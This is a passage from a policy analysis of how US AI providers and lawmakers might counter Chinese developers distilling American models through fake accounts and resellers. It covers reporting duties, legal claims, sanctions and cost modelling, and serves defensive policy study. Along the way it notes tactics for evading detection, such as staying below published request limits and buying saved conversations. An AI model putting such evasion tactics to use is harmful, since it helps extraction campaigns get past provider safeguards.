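Providers decide for themselves what to disclose. Anthropic has published the number of exchanges and accounts for many campaigns, while OpenAI and Google have done so for far fewer, so nobody can tell whether distillers prefer Claude or Anthropic reports more. If all providers had to report in the same format, the government could compare their reports and see when a group of accounts banned by one company reappeared at another. Maldonado writes in *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation* that existing law provides no systematic way for the government and the targeted companies to share intelligence. Huizenga's amendment would set up a confidential channel to the Commerce Department, but companies could choose whether to use it.

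A reporting duty needs a sensible threshold. If the law required a report on every flagged account, the provider with 10 million accounts in the earlier example would send the government the names of nearly 100,000 honest customers. If it required reports only on linked groups of accounts, the provider would file about 2,600 reports, nearly all of them correct under the example's favourable assumptions.

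A duty to report may also discourage providers from looking for distillation campaigns, because a company could avoid both the reports and the bad publicity by monitoring less. The November chip rule deals with a similar problem by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge. For model providers, lawmakers could combine the reporting duty with a minimum standard of monitoring.

### Minimum defences

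IAPS proposed such a standard in March 2026, calling on NIST to explore a regularly updated framework covering access controls, detection and monitoring, prevention, and response. IAPS expects smaller model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators to benefit most, because they lack the expertise to design good defences and their weaknesses create risks for everyone else. *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado, 2026) similarly calls for standards on detecting extraction, limiting API abuse and tracing who was responsible.

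The AI Cyber Defense Act would have NIST set standards, but only for distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would also have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from legitimate model sharing. As in the four hard cases, a provider's software would have difficulty identifying these entities, because a Chinese distiller with an American address looks much like an American customer.

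Linking accounts is a good candidate for a standard, but requiring providers to alter their models' answers would be a mistake, because this harms honest customers more reliably than distillers. Publishing limits would also show distillers what to avoid. If the standard required providers to investigate accounts with more than 100 requests a day, a reseller would set its software to stay below that limit. NIST could avoid this by specifying what providers must be able to detect and letting each provider choose its own thresholds.

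The standards in both proposals would start as guidance, and a provider that earns money from distillers has little reason to follow guidance. The government could give providers a reason by buying AI services only from companies that comply. Large developers might also require compliance from the cloud platforms and aggregators that carry their models.

### Answering for resellers, and liability for neglect

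Rules could make developers responsible for the resellers they authorise, as the 2024 proposal would have done for cloud companies. When requests come through an aggregator, this would help the developer see who is behind them and whether one customer is splitting a campaign among several hosts.

Aggregators would object to handing over their customer lists, since a developer could use them to sell to the customers directly. An aggregator could instead give each customer a random number and attach it to every request, using the same number for every host. If a customer divided a million requests among five hosts, the hosts could add up their counts without knowing the customer's name, and the aggregator would reveal the name only if the pattern looked suspicious. This would cost little, but it relies on the aggregator checking that one customer isn't using 50 different names.

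Anthropic has no contract with unauthorised resellers in China through which it could impose conditions, and American regulators can't inspect their offices there. A law that made Anthropic responsible for these resellers would in practice require it to detect them.

Liability would mean that a provider pays when its neglect lets a campaign through. Rivals who suffered from the campaign would have trouble claiming damages, because they would have to show how much of a competitor's success came from one provider's answers. A fixed fine avoids that problem. To deter a provider that makes a profit $m$ from a campaign and has a probability $q$ of being caught, the fine $F$ has to satisfy

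$$F > \frac{m}{q}$$

To deter a reseller that earns $50,000 from a campaign and gets caught one time in 20, a fine would have to exceed $1 million. Many resellers couldn't pay that, and some would close and reopen under another name. Fines would work better against cloud platforms and established aggregators, which have assets in the United States and a reputation to lose.

If providers face a large fine for each distiller they miss but no penalty for each honest customer they ban, they will ban too many people. Lawmakers could limit this by fining a provider for a missed distiller only if its defences fell below the minimum standard.

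### Objections to compulsory duties

Compliance costs burden small companies most. If the staff and software cost $2 million a year, that is 0.02% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales and 20% for one with $10 million. Industry groups have complained about the burden that the sanctions bill would put on cloud providers, and Just Security considers their concerns legitimate. IAPS sees some of the weakest points among small companies, so it would make more sense to base an exemption on what a company sells than on its size. A startup with its own modest model has little that a distiller wants, so the law could exempt it while still covering a startup of the same size that resells Claude.

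Privacy is harder to protect by careful drafting, because any identity check ends anonymous use for the people it covers. A journalist or dissident may have good reason not to show a chatbot company a passport, and a company that stores copies of passports may lose them to hackers. Providers could delete the ID after checking it and keep only a confirmation. That reduces what hackers can steal but doesn't help someone who can't safely show the ID. Free or low-volume accounts without an ID check would preserve some anonymity, but distillers could exploit them by spreading their requests across many accounts.

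Duties could also entrench the large developers, which can afford the checks and would probably help write the standards. The risk is greatest if the law enforces each provider's own terms of use. A developer that forbids customers to train competing models would then have a regulator helping it suppress competition, including from American startups. Maldonado objects that such terms are private contracts, which vary between providers, change often and forbid much that poses little security risk. Maldonado proposes that the sanctions bill instead target intentional account fraud combined with systematic extraction. A provider duty with the same focus would cover systematic extraction through fake accounts but not extraction by an American rival that registered openly.

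Distillers and honest customers could also move to providers abroad, where American duties don't apply. Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, told Johnson that the US industry is six to 12 months ahead of other countries, so a distiller who left American providers would usually have to copy a less capable model. The agent experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that this gap might not matter much for ordinary tasks. Honest customers who dislike identity checks have even less reason to stay. Common rules with allied countries would leave fewer places to go, and Maldonado suggests working with the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and France.

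### Sharing threat data under antitrust law

Providers could do part of this without any new duty by warning each other. Suppose a distiller splits ten accounts equally among five providers, and each provider has a test that catches half of fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. A provider that acts only when the test flags both of its accounts would catch the pair one time in four. If the five combined their results and acted on three flags out of ten, they would catch all ten accounts almost 95% of the time, with about the same rate of false alarms.

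Members of the Frontier Model Forum already have an information-sharing agreement, signed in March 2025, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. A year later OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect distillation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). According to Just Security, Bloomberg also reported that month that the exchange remained limited because the companies were unsure what antitrust law allowed. A Just Security analysis of antitrust uncertainty notes that the Forum has no startups or smaller companies, so its warnings don't reach many of the providers that need them most.

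Antitrust law forbids competitors from fixing prices, dividing up customers or, in many circumstances, jointly refusing to deal with someone. Anthropic would reveal almost nothing about its business by telling OpenAI that a certain payment card belongs to a distiller, but adding how many requests the customer buys and at what price would give a competitor useful commercial information. A shared list of banned customers is riskier still, because if all the leading developers agreed to refuse everyone on it, and one name belonged to an honest startup with a competing model, the startup could call this a boycott.

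According to Just Security, courts would probably allow narrow sharing of security information after weighing its benefits against any harm to competition. But they would decide case by case, and company lawyers tend to avoid that risk. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said that it shouldn't be an obstacle to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information, and Congress wrote an exemption into law in 2015. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that the 2014 statement did not cover information that might reveal business details or affect prices, and argues that this has made AI companies cautious.

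Companies can ask the agencies about a specific plan. A favourable letter from the Justice Department doesn't rule out a later case but makes one much less likely, according to ProMarket. Such letters often take months, though, while a reseller can replace a banned account within hours. In February 2026 the two agencies asked for comments on new guidance on collaboration between competitors. CEI, a free-market think tank, asked them to include a safe harbour for AI safety and security, which would protect companies from liability as long as they met stated conditions.

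Latta's amendment contains a fairly careful exemption for sharing information. It protects companies that exchange information in good faith and only to deal with a listed security risk. Systematic querying designed to distill a model is listed, but only if the distillation benefits China or another "covered nation", or creates a substantial risk of something like a weapon or an attack on infrastructure. Companies therefore couldn't normally use the exemption to act together against an American startup. It doesn't permit boycotts or exchanges of price information. A company that relies on it has to prove that it qualifies, and the government can ask a court to stop abuses.

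The same amendment would let developers agree to delay or limit the training and release of AI models if they notify the government first. This is a much larger exemption, because an agreement to sell less or sell later is close to what antitrust law exists to prevent. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators were also pursuing an exemption and that the AI safety debate had given the effort new significance. By then the leading developers were asking permission to slow down together. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse, and the Trump administration called it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

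These objections are weak against sharing the payment details of fake accounts. Some lawyers doubt that even the wider cooperation needs a new law. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have more room to work together on safety than the debate suggests. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still discussing whether existing law was enough or the agencies had to clarify it. Congress could avoid most of the dispute by passing only the part of Latta's amendment on sharing threat data. The agencies could give much the same reassurance in a joint statement without waiting for Congress.

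## Sanctions and legal claims against distillers

Providers that share threat data can close a distiller's accounts sooner, but a lawsuit or sanction could harm the distiller much more than losing accounts. American politicians often call distillation theft, which suggests that somebody owns a model's answers. US law offers little support for that idea, but more for action against the fake accounts that distillers use to get the answers.

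### Who owns an answer

Copyright protects original expression, and Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* cites Thaler v. Perlmutter, in which a US court confirmed that the author must be human. Anthropic therefore has no copyright in what Claude writes, although a customer who contributed enough of the text might. Copyright may protect the model's software, but a distiller never receives it. The model's way of reasoning is probably not protected. In Lotus v. Borland, a court refused to protect a program's menu structure because it was a method of operation.

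The Supreme Court held in Feist v. Rural that hard work alone doesn't create copyright, so spending billions of dollars on a model wouldn't by itself support a provider's copyright claim. Courts have also let companies reverse engineer a rival's software to learn how it works, and Monash Lens compares distillation to this practice. But the comparison assumes lawful access, and the accused companies allegedly lied to get access.

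Patents could protect a training method, but the provider would have to publish it first, and a distiller can usually copy the results without using the method.

Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. An AI company's weights and training data easily meet this test, but a distiller never sees them. It sees only the model's answers, which are hardly secret, since anyone with an account can obtain them, keep them and show them to others. This access makes distillation possible, and it also weakens a trade secret claim against the distiller.

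A provider could reply that a collection of millions of answers is not public, even if each answer is. The closest precedent Sokhansanj discusses is Compulife v. Newman, a case over the mass scraping of online life insurance quotes. Anyone could look up a quote, but the defendant had allegedly collected enough of the underlying database to become a competitive threat. A federal appeals court allowed the trade secret claim to proceed.

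But Compulife had a secret database before anyone scraped it, whereas a provider has no hidden store of 13 million answers, because its model writes each one on request. Even 13 million answers don't reveal the model's weights, which weakens the argument that the weights are the secret and the answers are pieces of it. The Compulife case also involved allegations of copied software code, and nobody has accused the distillers of that.

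Hidden reasoning traces are better candidates for trade secret protection because providers deliberately withhold them. Sokhansanj accepts that the case would be different if distillers obtained full traces, and Javaheri and colleagues showed that this is possible. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic stopped users from modifying their conversation history in October, which makes extraction harder. Such measures would also help Anthropic show a court that it had tried to keep the traces secret. A distiller that only reconstructs the reasoning from summaries, as Moonshot allegedly tried to do, has a better defence because Anthropic chose to show it the summaries.

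### Broken terms and unauthorised access

Breach of contract is the easiest claim to describe, because the terms forbid customers to train competing models and the distiller trained one. But it is one of the hardest to win damages for. The provider has to identify the company behind the accounts and show that it agreed to the terms. If a reseller opened the accounts, the reseller agreed to the terms but the distiller may not have. The provider also has to prove a loss. In the running example, a distiller buying at the official price paid the provider $975,000, so any loss would have to come from later competition with the student model.

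The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US hacking law, applies to people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. Breaking a promise about how to use a model's answers generally doesn't violate it. According to Sokhansanj, the Supreme Court in Van Buren v. United States (2021) read the law as covering people who reach parts of a system that are closed to them, but not people who look up information they are allowed to see and then use it for an improper purpose.

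Deception about identity is more serious. In United States v. Cuomo, an appeals court upheld CFAA convictions of defendants who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to get protected records. Sokhansanj thinks the law could similarly apply to distillers who use false accounts or proxies to return after a provider has cut them off. The likely results for different kinds of distiller are:

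| What the distiller did | Breach of contract | Unauthorised access under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|
| Trained a rival model through an account in its own name | yes, if the terms forbid it | probably not |
| Opened accounts from an excluded country under false details | yes, but hard to trace | arguable |
| Returned under new names after a ban | yes, but hard to trace | stronger |
| Used other people's login details | doubtful if it never accepted the terms | strongest |
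| Bought saved conversations from a reseller | probably not, since it agreed to nothing | probably not, since it accessed nothing |

Neither Van Buren nor Cuomo involved a language model, so the last column is partly a guess. Still, the table suggests that a distiller's legal risk depends on how it obtained the model's answers. A careful developer could reduce that risk by letting a reseller obtain the answers by fraud and then buying the records.

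Even a strong claim may achieve little against a company in China. Just Security notes that prosecutors would struggle to enforce an indictment against anyone there, whichever law they used. A civil judgment would also be hard to enforce unless the company has property in the United States.

### Sanctions without proof of theft

The US government can act against a distiller without settling who owns a model's answers. To put a company on the Entity List, BIS needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or might do so. According to Just Security, the published evidence of the distillation campaigns meets that standard.

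Z.AI's record suggests that a listing does little to stop distillation directly. BIS listed the company, then called Zhipu AI, in January 2025 for advancing China's military modernisation. Anthropic and the US agencies nevertheless accuse it of distilling American models in 2026. A listing restricts shipments of chips and other controlled goods, but a distiller needs accounts, which Chinese resellers sell without applying for US export licences.

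The indirect effect on access to computing could be larger. Moonshot usually goes six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But the November rule on remote access already threatens that computing, so an Entity List entry would do less additional harm to Moonshot now than it would have a year ago.

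Officials have also been reluctant to use the list against a prominent developer. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a June Reuters report that an interagency committee had approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies the year before, but the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Officials' case against DeepSeek was based on its alleged support for China's military and intelligence services. If the administration wouldn't list DeepSeek on those grounds, it seems unlikely to do so for distillation alone.

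Blocking sanctions are much harsher. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the President can declare a national emergency, freeze a foreign company's property in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation in July. Zhou reports that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer of open-weight models on the Entity List for distillation. In November the government added Megaspeed and an Alibaba subsidiary to the list, but for suspected chip diversion.

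The government imposed sanctions over stolen AI technology on 19 October, in a case unrelated to distillation. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, had taken thousands of pages of confidential documents, some about the design of Google's AI chips. A jury convicted Ding in January of economic espionage and trade secret theft. The judge later overturned the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding had acted for the Chinese government, and Ding received a one-year prison sentence in September, according to Nasz Dziennik's *USA* (2026).

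IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reports that the sanctions cover Ding's company and four entities linked to its investor, the venture capital firm MiraclePlus. Their legal basis is the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act (PAIPA), a 2022 law against significant theft of trade secrets. The Treasury notice reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026) blocks one fund's property and forbids all transactions with the fund except imports of goods.

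PAIPA suits Ding's case because Google had kept the documents secret. To use it against MiniMax, officials would have to treat answers that Anthropic sells to the public as trade secrets, and whether they qualify is unsettled, according to Just Security. Sokhansanj warns that treating them as trade secrets could eventually affect private lawsuits too. An American startup that trained on a competitor's outputs might then face claims for trade secret theft as well as breach of contract.

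### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Congress could avoid the dispute over trade secrets by defining distillation as a separate wrong. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced H.R. 8283, a bill to do this, on 15 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later. It had not become law by early December.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) defines its central term, "model extraction attack", as extracting a closed-source model's capabilities without authorisation to train or improve another model. The distiller must also have bypassed access controls, used false or unauthorised credentials, or broken terms that specifically forbid training on the outputs. Officials may infer the purpose from the volume, timing and coordination of the requests, which are much the same clues that Anthropic used.

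Because any one of the three is enough, a company could count as an "attacker" without deceiving anybody. The bill covers only foreign persons, so a French startup that used Claude under its own name to train a competing model would qualify, but an American company that did the same would not. The bill doesn't protect OpenAI's GPT-oss, because its weights are public. It also might not cover a lab that bought saved conversations, as SenseTime allegedly did, because the definition refers to querying the model and the lab sent no queries.

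The bill puts resellers in a separate category, "fraudulent account network providers". It includes any foreign entity that knowingly sells accounts to people or companies in China whom the model owner's location rules exclude. The category would therefore cover a transfer station that served only students, even if none of them distilled anything. The bill exempts services that only help people reach the open internet.

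If the bill became law, the Secretary of State would have 180 days to determine who had carried out attacks and who ran account networks. By day 210, the Commerce Department would have to report the findings to Congress and publish advice on detecting and preventing attacks. The State Department would publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of those found to have carried out or directed attacks in the past year. Huizenga's June amendment would move the assessment and the list from State to Commerce.

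By day 210, a committee of agencies would also vote on adding attackers to the Entity List, but only for attacks that take place after the first assessment is complete. If officials took all 180 days for the assessment, an attack would have to happen and come to their attention within the next 30 days to count. Alibaba's spring 2026 campaign would be excluded, although BIS could still list Alibaba under its existing powers. The bill's power to block property covers past attacks too, but the President would not have to use it.

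Critics worry that publishing the list could by itself harm a company. The Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) describes a concern that the government could rely too heavily on what AI companies disclose, without independent verification. Critics want Congress to require a public summary of the evidence for each accusation. The dating errors in the agencies' September advisory are a good argument for this, because a summary would let the accused company point out such mistakes. However, distillers might also learn from it how a provider caught them.

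The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) assumes that the bill's export controls and sanctions would affect very few additional people and companies. It estimates that the bill would cost the agencies $35 million through 2031 and American businesses far less than $214 million a year, the level at which a private-sector mandate counts as large. But the estimate depends on which companies the government sanctions, because blocking Alibaba alone could affect far more American businesses than blocking a dozen resellers.

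### Sanctions in stages

Just Security's proposal, published in March, is meant to use sanctions to change behaviour as well as punish it. BIS would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. If they continued distilling, the President would issue an order under IEEPA forbidding American cloud companies to rent them computing for training. The order would also allow sanctions on individual executives and researchers, and on the resellers that supplied the accounts. The government would block all the companies' property only if this failed. At each stage, it would state what the companies had to do to get relief, such as dismantling their account networks.

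A developer deciding whether to distil has to compare its gain $G$ with the loss $S$ that a sanction would cause, multiplied by the probability $q$ that the sanction follows. The threat works if

$$qS > G$$

In the running example, buying the answers at the lowest resale price instead of generating them saves the developer about $290,000. If a sanction would cost the developer $20 million, a 1.5% chance of being sanctioned is enough to cancel that saving. But if the answers teach a skill worth $10 million that the developer can't produce itself, the chance has to exceed 50% to outweigh the gain.

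The operators of these campaigns have so far faced very few visible penalties, which gives developers reason to believe that $q$ is small. $S$ can also shrink, because a company that has already lost its chip supply for other reasons, as Z.AI may have, has less to lose from another listing. This favours holding back the harshest measures, as Just Security suggests, but only if the government is willing to use them eventually. A later Just Security article defends the President's discretion under H.R. 8283 on the related ground that a government that must impose sanctions automatically has nothing to offer a company that stops distilling.

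Sokhansanj accepts sanctions as a possible tool but expects them to be better at punishing distillers than at stopping distillation. Until the government has run the tests he proposes, he would concentrate on fraudulent access. His position is closer to Just Security's than it looks, because Just Security also writes that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any particular company. It describes the assessment in H.R. 8283 as a way to find out. Congress could require the assessment now and decide on new sanctions once it has the results.

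### Subsidiaries, retaliation and American users

A company under sanctions can keep operating through another company. Kharon, a risk intelligence firm, found that listed Chinese technology companies had set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks. BIS wrote a rule that would extend each listing to companies at least half owned by a listed one, but suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China. Blocking sanctions automatically cover companies at least half owned by a sanctioned one. Automatic coverage works against openly owned subsidiaries, but not against shell companies whose owners nobody can identify, and the Megaspeed case shows how long it can take to identify an owner.

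Sanctions also don't reach other developers that have already benefited. If a Chinese company publishes a distilled model's weights, its competitors can learn from that model without contacting an American provider.

Retaliation is a greater obstacle. American AI companies sell little in China, so Beijing would more likely retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, as it has before. The United States can't separate heavy rare earths in meaningful quantities and has few reserves for a long interruption. Just Security recommends tying each step to documented conduct, stating how the company can end the sanctions and preparing contingency plans. The first two might persuade Beijing to respond mildly, but contingency plans can't make up for the country's lack of separation plants. Until it has them, Chinese companies can reasonably doubt that Washington would block a national champion.

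Beijing objects even to narrow measures. It strongly opposed the October sanctions, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), although they affected only a small startup and its investors.

Sanctions would also burden American companies, many of which have built products on Chinese open-weight models. Just Security concedes that blocking sanctions would raise hard questions for them. Suppose a hospital software company runs a Qwen model on its own servers. It no longer needs anything from Alibaba, but its lawyers would have to decide whether it could keep using the model under Alibaba's licence, download the next version or pay for support. The Treasury could issue a general licence, which permits a whole class of transactions, for models already in use. This would protect the software company, but it would also preserve part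 of the model's market when the government wants to punish its developer.

### The labs' own training data

After Anthropic's February disclosure, Elon Musk called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Copyright owners are suing American labs over text the labs scraped from the web. Testifying in Musk v. Altman, Musk acknowledged that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to at least some extent, and added that AI companies generally distil each other's models.

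In response, Just Security points to the distillers' fake accounts and argues that American courts can hold the labs responsible for any infringement. It also argues that the government has an interest in keeping American capabilities out of Chinese military systems regardless of how the labs behaved.

These answers work better for some measures than for others. A lab that defends its own training on other people's published text can hardly call it theft when someone trains on text the lab sold. The charge of hypocrisy is therefore strong against proposals to make model outputs a kind of property, but much weaker against prosecuting someone who used stolen credentials, which the labs' scraping doesn't excuse.

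The military argument for a listing doesn't depend on the distillation charge, but it requires different evidence. The Jamestown Foundation, a US think tank, has documented dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek models. These contracts are good evidence that the military uses DeepSeek's work, and they would support a listing on that ground, but they don't show that answers from Claude or GPT improved those systems.

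## What the three levers do together

Sanctions add to the costs a distiller already faces. It has to obtain the teacher's answers and train the student, obstacles along the way cost it time, and the US government may punish it. The total is roughly

$$C = \min_i\,(p_i + e_i) + K + vT + qS$$

The first term is the cost of getting the answers through the cheapest open channel. The last is the expected penalty, which is the probability $q$ of a sanction times its cost $S$. $K$ is the cost of the student's computing, and each of the $T$ months of delay costs the developer $v$.

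A distiller needs both answers from the model and computing power, so the costs of the two add up. Closing one access channel, however, only moves the distiller to the next cheapest channel.

### The running example with all its costs

Resellers supply the example's answers for $58,500 to $175,500. If every reseller disappeared, the distiller's own model could write the data for $350,000, while genuine accounts with verified identities would cost up to $925,000. So even the strictest access restrictions can't push the first term above $350,000, except for problems the distiller's model can't solve.

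A distiller may also need fewer answers than the example assumes. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1. At the official price of $15 per million, those tokens would cost $60,000.

Pretraining, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning together take about 2.15 million H100-hours, which cost $5.4 million at the earlier rate of $2.50 an hour. Suppose all three levers work well. Resellers are gone, and computing costs the developer twice as much because it must pay higher rents or use less efficient chips. The new model comes out three months late, at an assumed loss of $5 million a month, and there is a 5% chance of a sanction that costs $20 million.

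| Cost | Weak levers | Strong levers | What raises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's answers | $58,500 | $700,000 | access restrictions, provider duties |
| Student's computing | $5.4 million | $10.8 million | chip export controls |
| Delay | none | $15 million | access restrictions, chip export controls |
| Expected penalty | none | $1 million | sanctions, and records that identify the distiller |
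| Total | $5.4 million | $27.5 million | |

The answers account for only 3% of the increase. Delay accounts for about two thirds, but that share depends on the assumption that each month of delay costs the developer $5 million. If a month's delay cost $1 million, computing would cost more than the delay.

A fivefold increase in cost doesn't necessarily change a developer's decision. A developer that expects the model to bring in $50 million will go ahead at either cost. A company that already has a good base model also avoids most of the extra computing cost, paying only about $380,000 for computing, or $13,000 if it only fine-tunes.

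### How the levers reinforce each other

Under strong levers, the answers in the table cost $700,000 instead of $350,000 because of the chip controls. These controls double the cost of computing, which doubles the cost of having one's own model write the training data. Chip controls therefore raise the limit on what access restrictions can achieve.

The two levers also jointly affect the finished model. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. Epoch AI's rough guess is that training on a stronger model's outputs can make up for a several-fold shortage of computing, but probably not a tenfold one. The evidence for this is thin. For example, Ai2's Olmo 3 outperformed other open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its training.

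If the true factor is three, a developer with a tenth of an American competitor's computing gets results as if it had 30%. Halving its computing would reduce that to 15%, and taking away its teacher model would reduce it to 10%. Doing both would leave it with 5%, because the two levers' effects on capability multiply even though their dollar costs add.

Sanctions interact less helpfully with access restrictions. If a sanction would cost a distiller $20 million, cutting the risk of being sanctioned by one percentage point is worth $200,000, more than the price difference between the cheapest and most expensive resellers. That gives the distiller even more reason to buy saved conversations, which are harder to trace to it than fake accounts. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, suggests that direct campaigns may be simple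 enough to stop but that the trade in saved conversations remains elusive.

### The delays reported in late 2026

On 26 November, Reuters reported in a story carried by The Business Times that the levers were slowing Chinese developers down. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month, but two people familiar with the matter said it was behind schedule. One of them partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. The same person said that Z.AI had hoped to finish by the end of the year, but that the new limits on overseas computing could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

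If Moonshot lost its overseas computing and its release cycle doubled to twelve months, as it expects, Kimi K4 would slip to around mid-2027. Constantin adds that one of Reuters' sources said safeguards had already slowed Moonshot's work, and that the company was trying to rent more computing in Europe. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, by Cornelißen (2026), cites a report in The Information that NVIDIA chips abroad had been crucial to developing Kimi K3.

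The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that Moonshot also cancelled a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. NVIDIA's B300, a Blackwell chip, rented for about $7.19 an hour in November. At that price, $150 million would rent about 2,400 of them for a year. Suppliers need a licence once a data centre reaches about 330 B200s. The article doesn't explain the cancellation, but the November rule was meant to prevent deals of this size.

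Anonymous employees are good sources for a company's release plans, and their account of GLM-5.5 fits the fact that the model had not appeared by 26 November. They are less reliable on why it was late. Only one person blamed the safeguards, and someone working on a late project may prefer that explanation to the company's own mistakes.

The chip rule is very unlikely to have caused Z.AI to miss its November date. It took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already served Chinese companies have until February to get a licence. Some operators may have turned Chinese customers away earlier, but the safeguards had much more time to cause a delay.

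Z.AI may also have had ordinary engineering problems. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model Z.AI had been building on, and larger training runs are harder to keep stable. Z.AI was also starting up its own data centre with Chinese chips, and engineers usually have to adapt their software to run on them.

On 23 November, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which is based on its existing model with 750 billion parameters. Constantin calls it a stopgap, which suggests Z.AI knew GLM-5.5 would be late. But GLM-5.4 may also have added to the delay by tying up engineers and chips. Z.AI says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If so, the company had less reason to hurry with GLM-5.5. In either case, Z.AI could still improve a model it already had.

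Moonshot's twelve-month figure is a forecast that depends on a complete loss of overseas computing, which had not happened. Kimi K3 came out in mid-July, so its successor would not normally be due until January.

The News International also reports an estimate from inside DeepSeek. In October, researchers there estimated that they were three to six months behind the best American models and expected the gap to grow to nine months if they lost all access to distillation. They can see what distilled data does for their own models, so their estimate deserves more weight than an outsider's. But a complete loss of access is unlikely while a company in Moonshot's position can switch to Google's and Meta's models. Retellings can easily omit the condition that all access is lost. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) applies the nine-month figure to Chinese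 models in general.

Together, the reports make it likely that safeguards have delayed at least two Chinese developers. It is unclear how long the delays were or how much the chip rule will add to them.

### What a few months are worth

A delay of three months would matter little in an industry that changed slowly. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous author scaling01 (2026) puts the doubling time for AI programming ability at about four months. The measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. At that rate, a developer that is $d$ months behind can handle tasks

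$$2^{-d/4}$$

times as long as the leader can. If the best American model handles 20-hour tasks, a developer six months behind handles tasks of about seven hours, and one that is nine months behind handles tasks of about four. The additional three months cost it 40% of its range.

Estimates of the actual gap depend on how it is measured. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 matched what American models had achieved 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier. Projecting current trends forward gives a larger gap, with Moonshot and Z.AI matching Anthropic's Mythos Preview eight to nine months after its release. Epoch AI puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. A nine-month lag would be well within that range, so it wouldn't prove that the levers had worked.

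China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a performance gap of about 3%, the lowest on record. A percentage like this gives little indication of how far behind China is in time. Claude Fable 5 scores 163 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Kimi K3 scores 158, which is also a 3% difference, but that percentage has no particular meaning because the index has no natural zero.

The effect of a longer release cycle also depends on what the company does with the extra time. Its newest model is three months old on average if it releases every six months, and six months old if it releases every twelve. If each new model improves twice as much as before, the longer cycle sets the company back only three months on average. But if each model improves only as much as it used to in six months, the company progresses at half its former speed and falls another six months behind every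 year.

Delaying a developer doesn't prevent it from eventually getting an ability, but in commercial or military competition delay can be enough, because a company that keeps improving can stay ahead of one that is always several months late. That lead lasts only if the levers keep working. The distiller keeps the answers it has already saved, though they become less valuable as models improve.

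With a dangerous ability, the date competitors reach it matters more than the size of the lead. According to Uren, Anthropic warned lawmakers in June that distillation would help Chinese companies match Mythos Preview in cyberattacks sooner. On scaling01's trend, Moonshot would match Mythos Preview's general ability around 23 December 2026, and a three-month delay would move that to late March 2027. Hospitals and banks could use the extra time to fix vulnerabilities in their software, but if they didn't, the delay would only postpone the attacks.

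Delay would also be valuable if American companies wanted to slow down to make their models safer. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that the key question would then be how the gap changes during the slowdown. A Chinese developer would keep making progress with its own chips, data and researchers, but the progress it gets from copying American models would slow if American companies stopped releasing better ones. tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves particular attention because it may contribute a lot to Chinese progress and is comparatively easy to reduce.

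### One published model is enough

Chinese developers often publish their weights, so a successful distiller may pass on the abilities it gained to companies that never contacted an American provider. Just Security cites an analysis by the Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology, which describes how other Chinese labs adopt the abilities of a few companies by using those companies' open-weight releases and published techniques. Similarly, aiproem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* cites unnamed people who say that DeepSeek supplies a strong open base model and the other Chinese companies close most of the remaining gap in the later stages of training.

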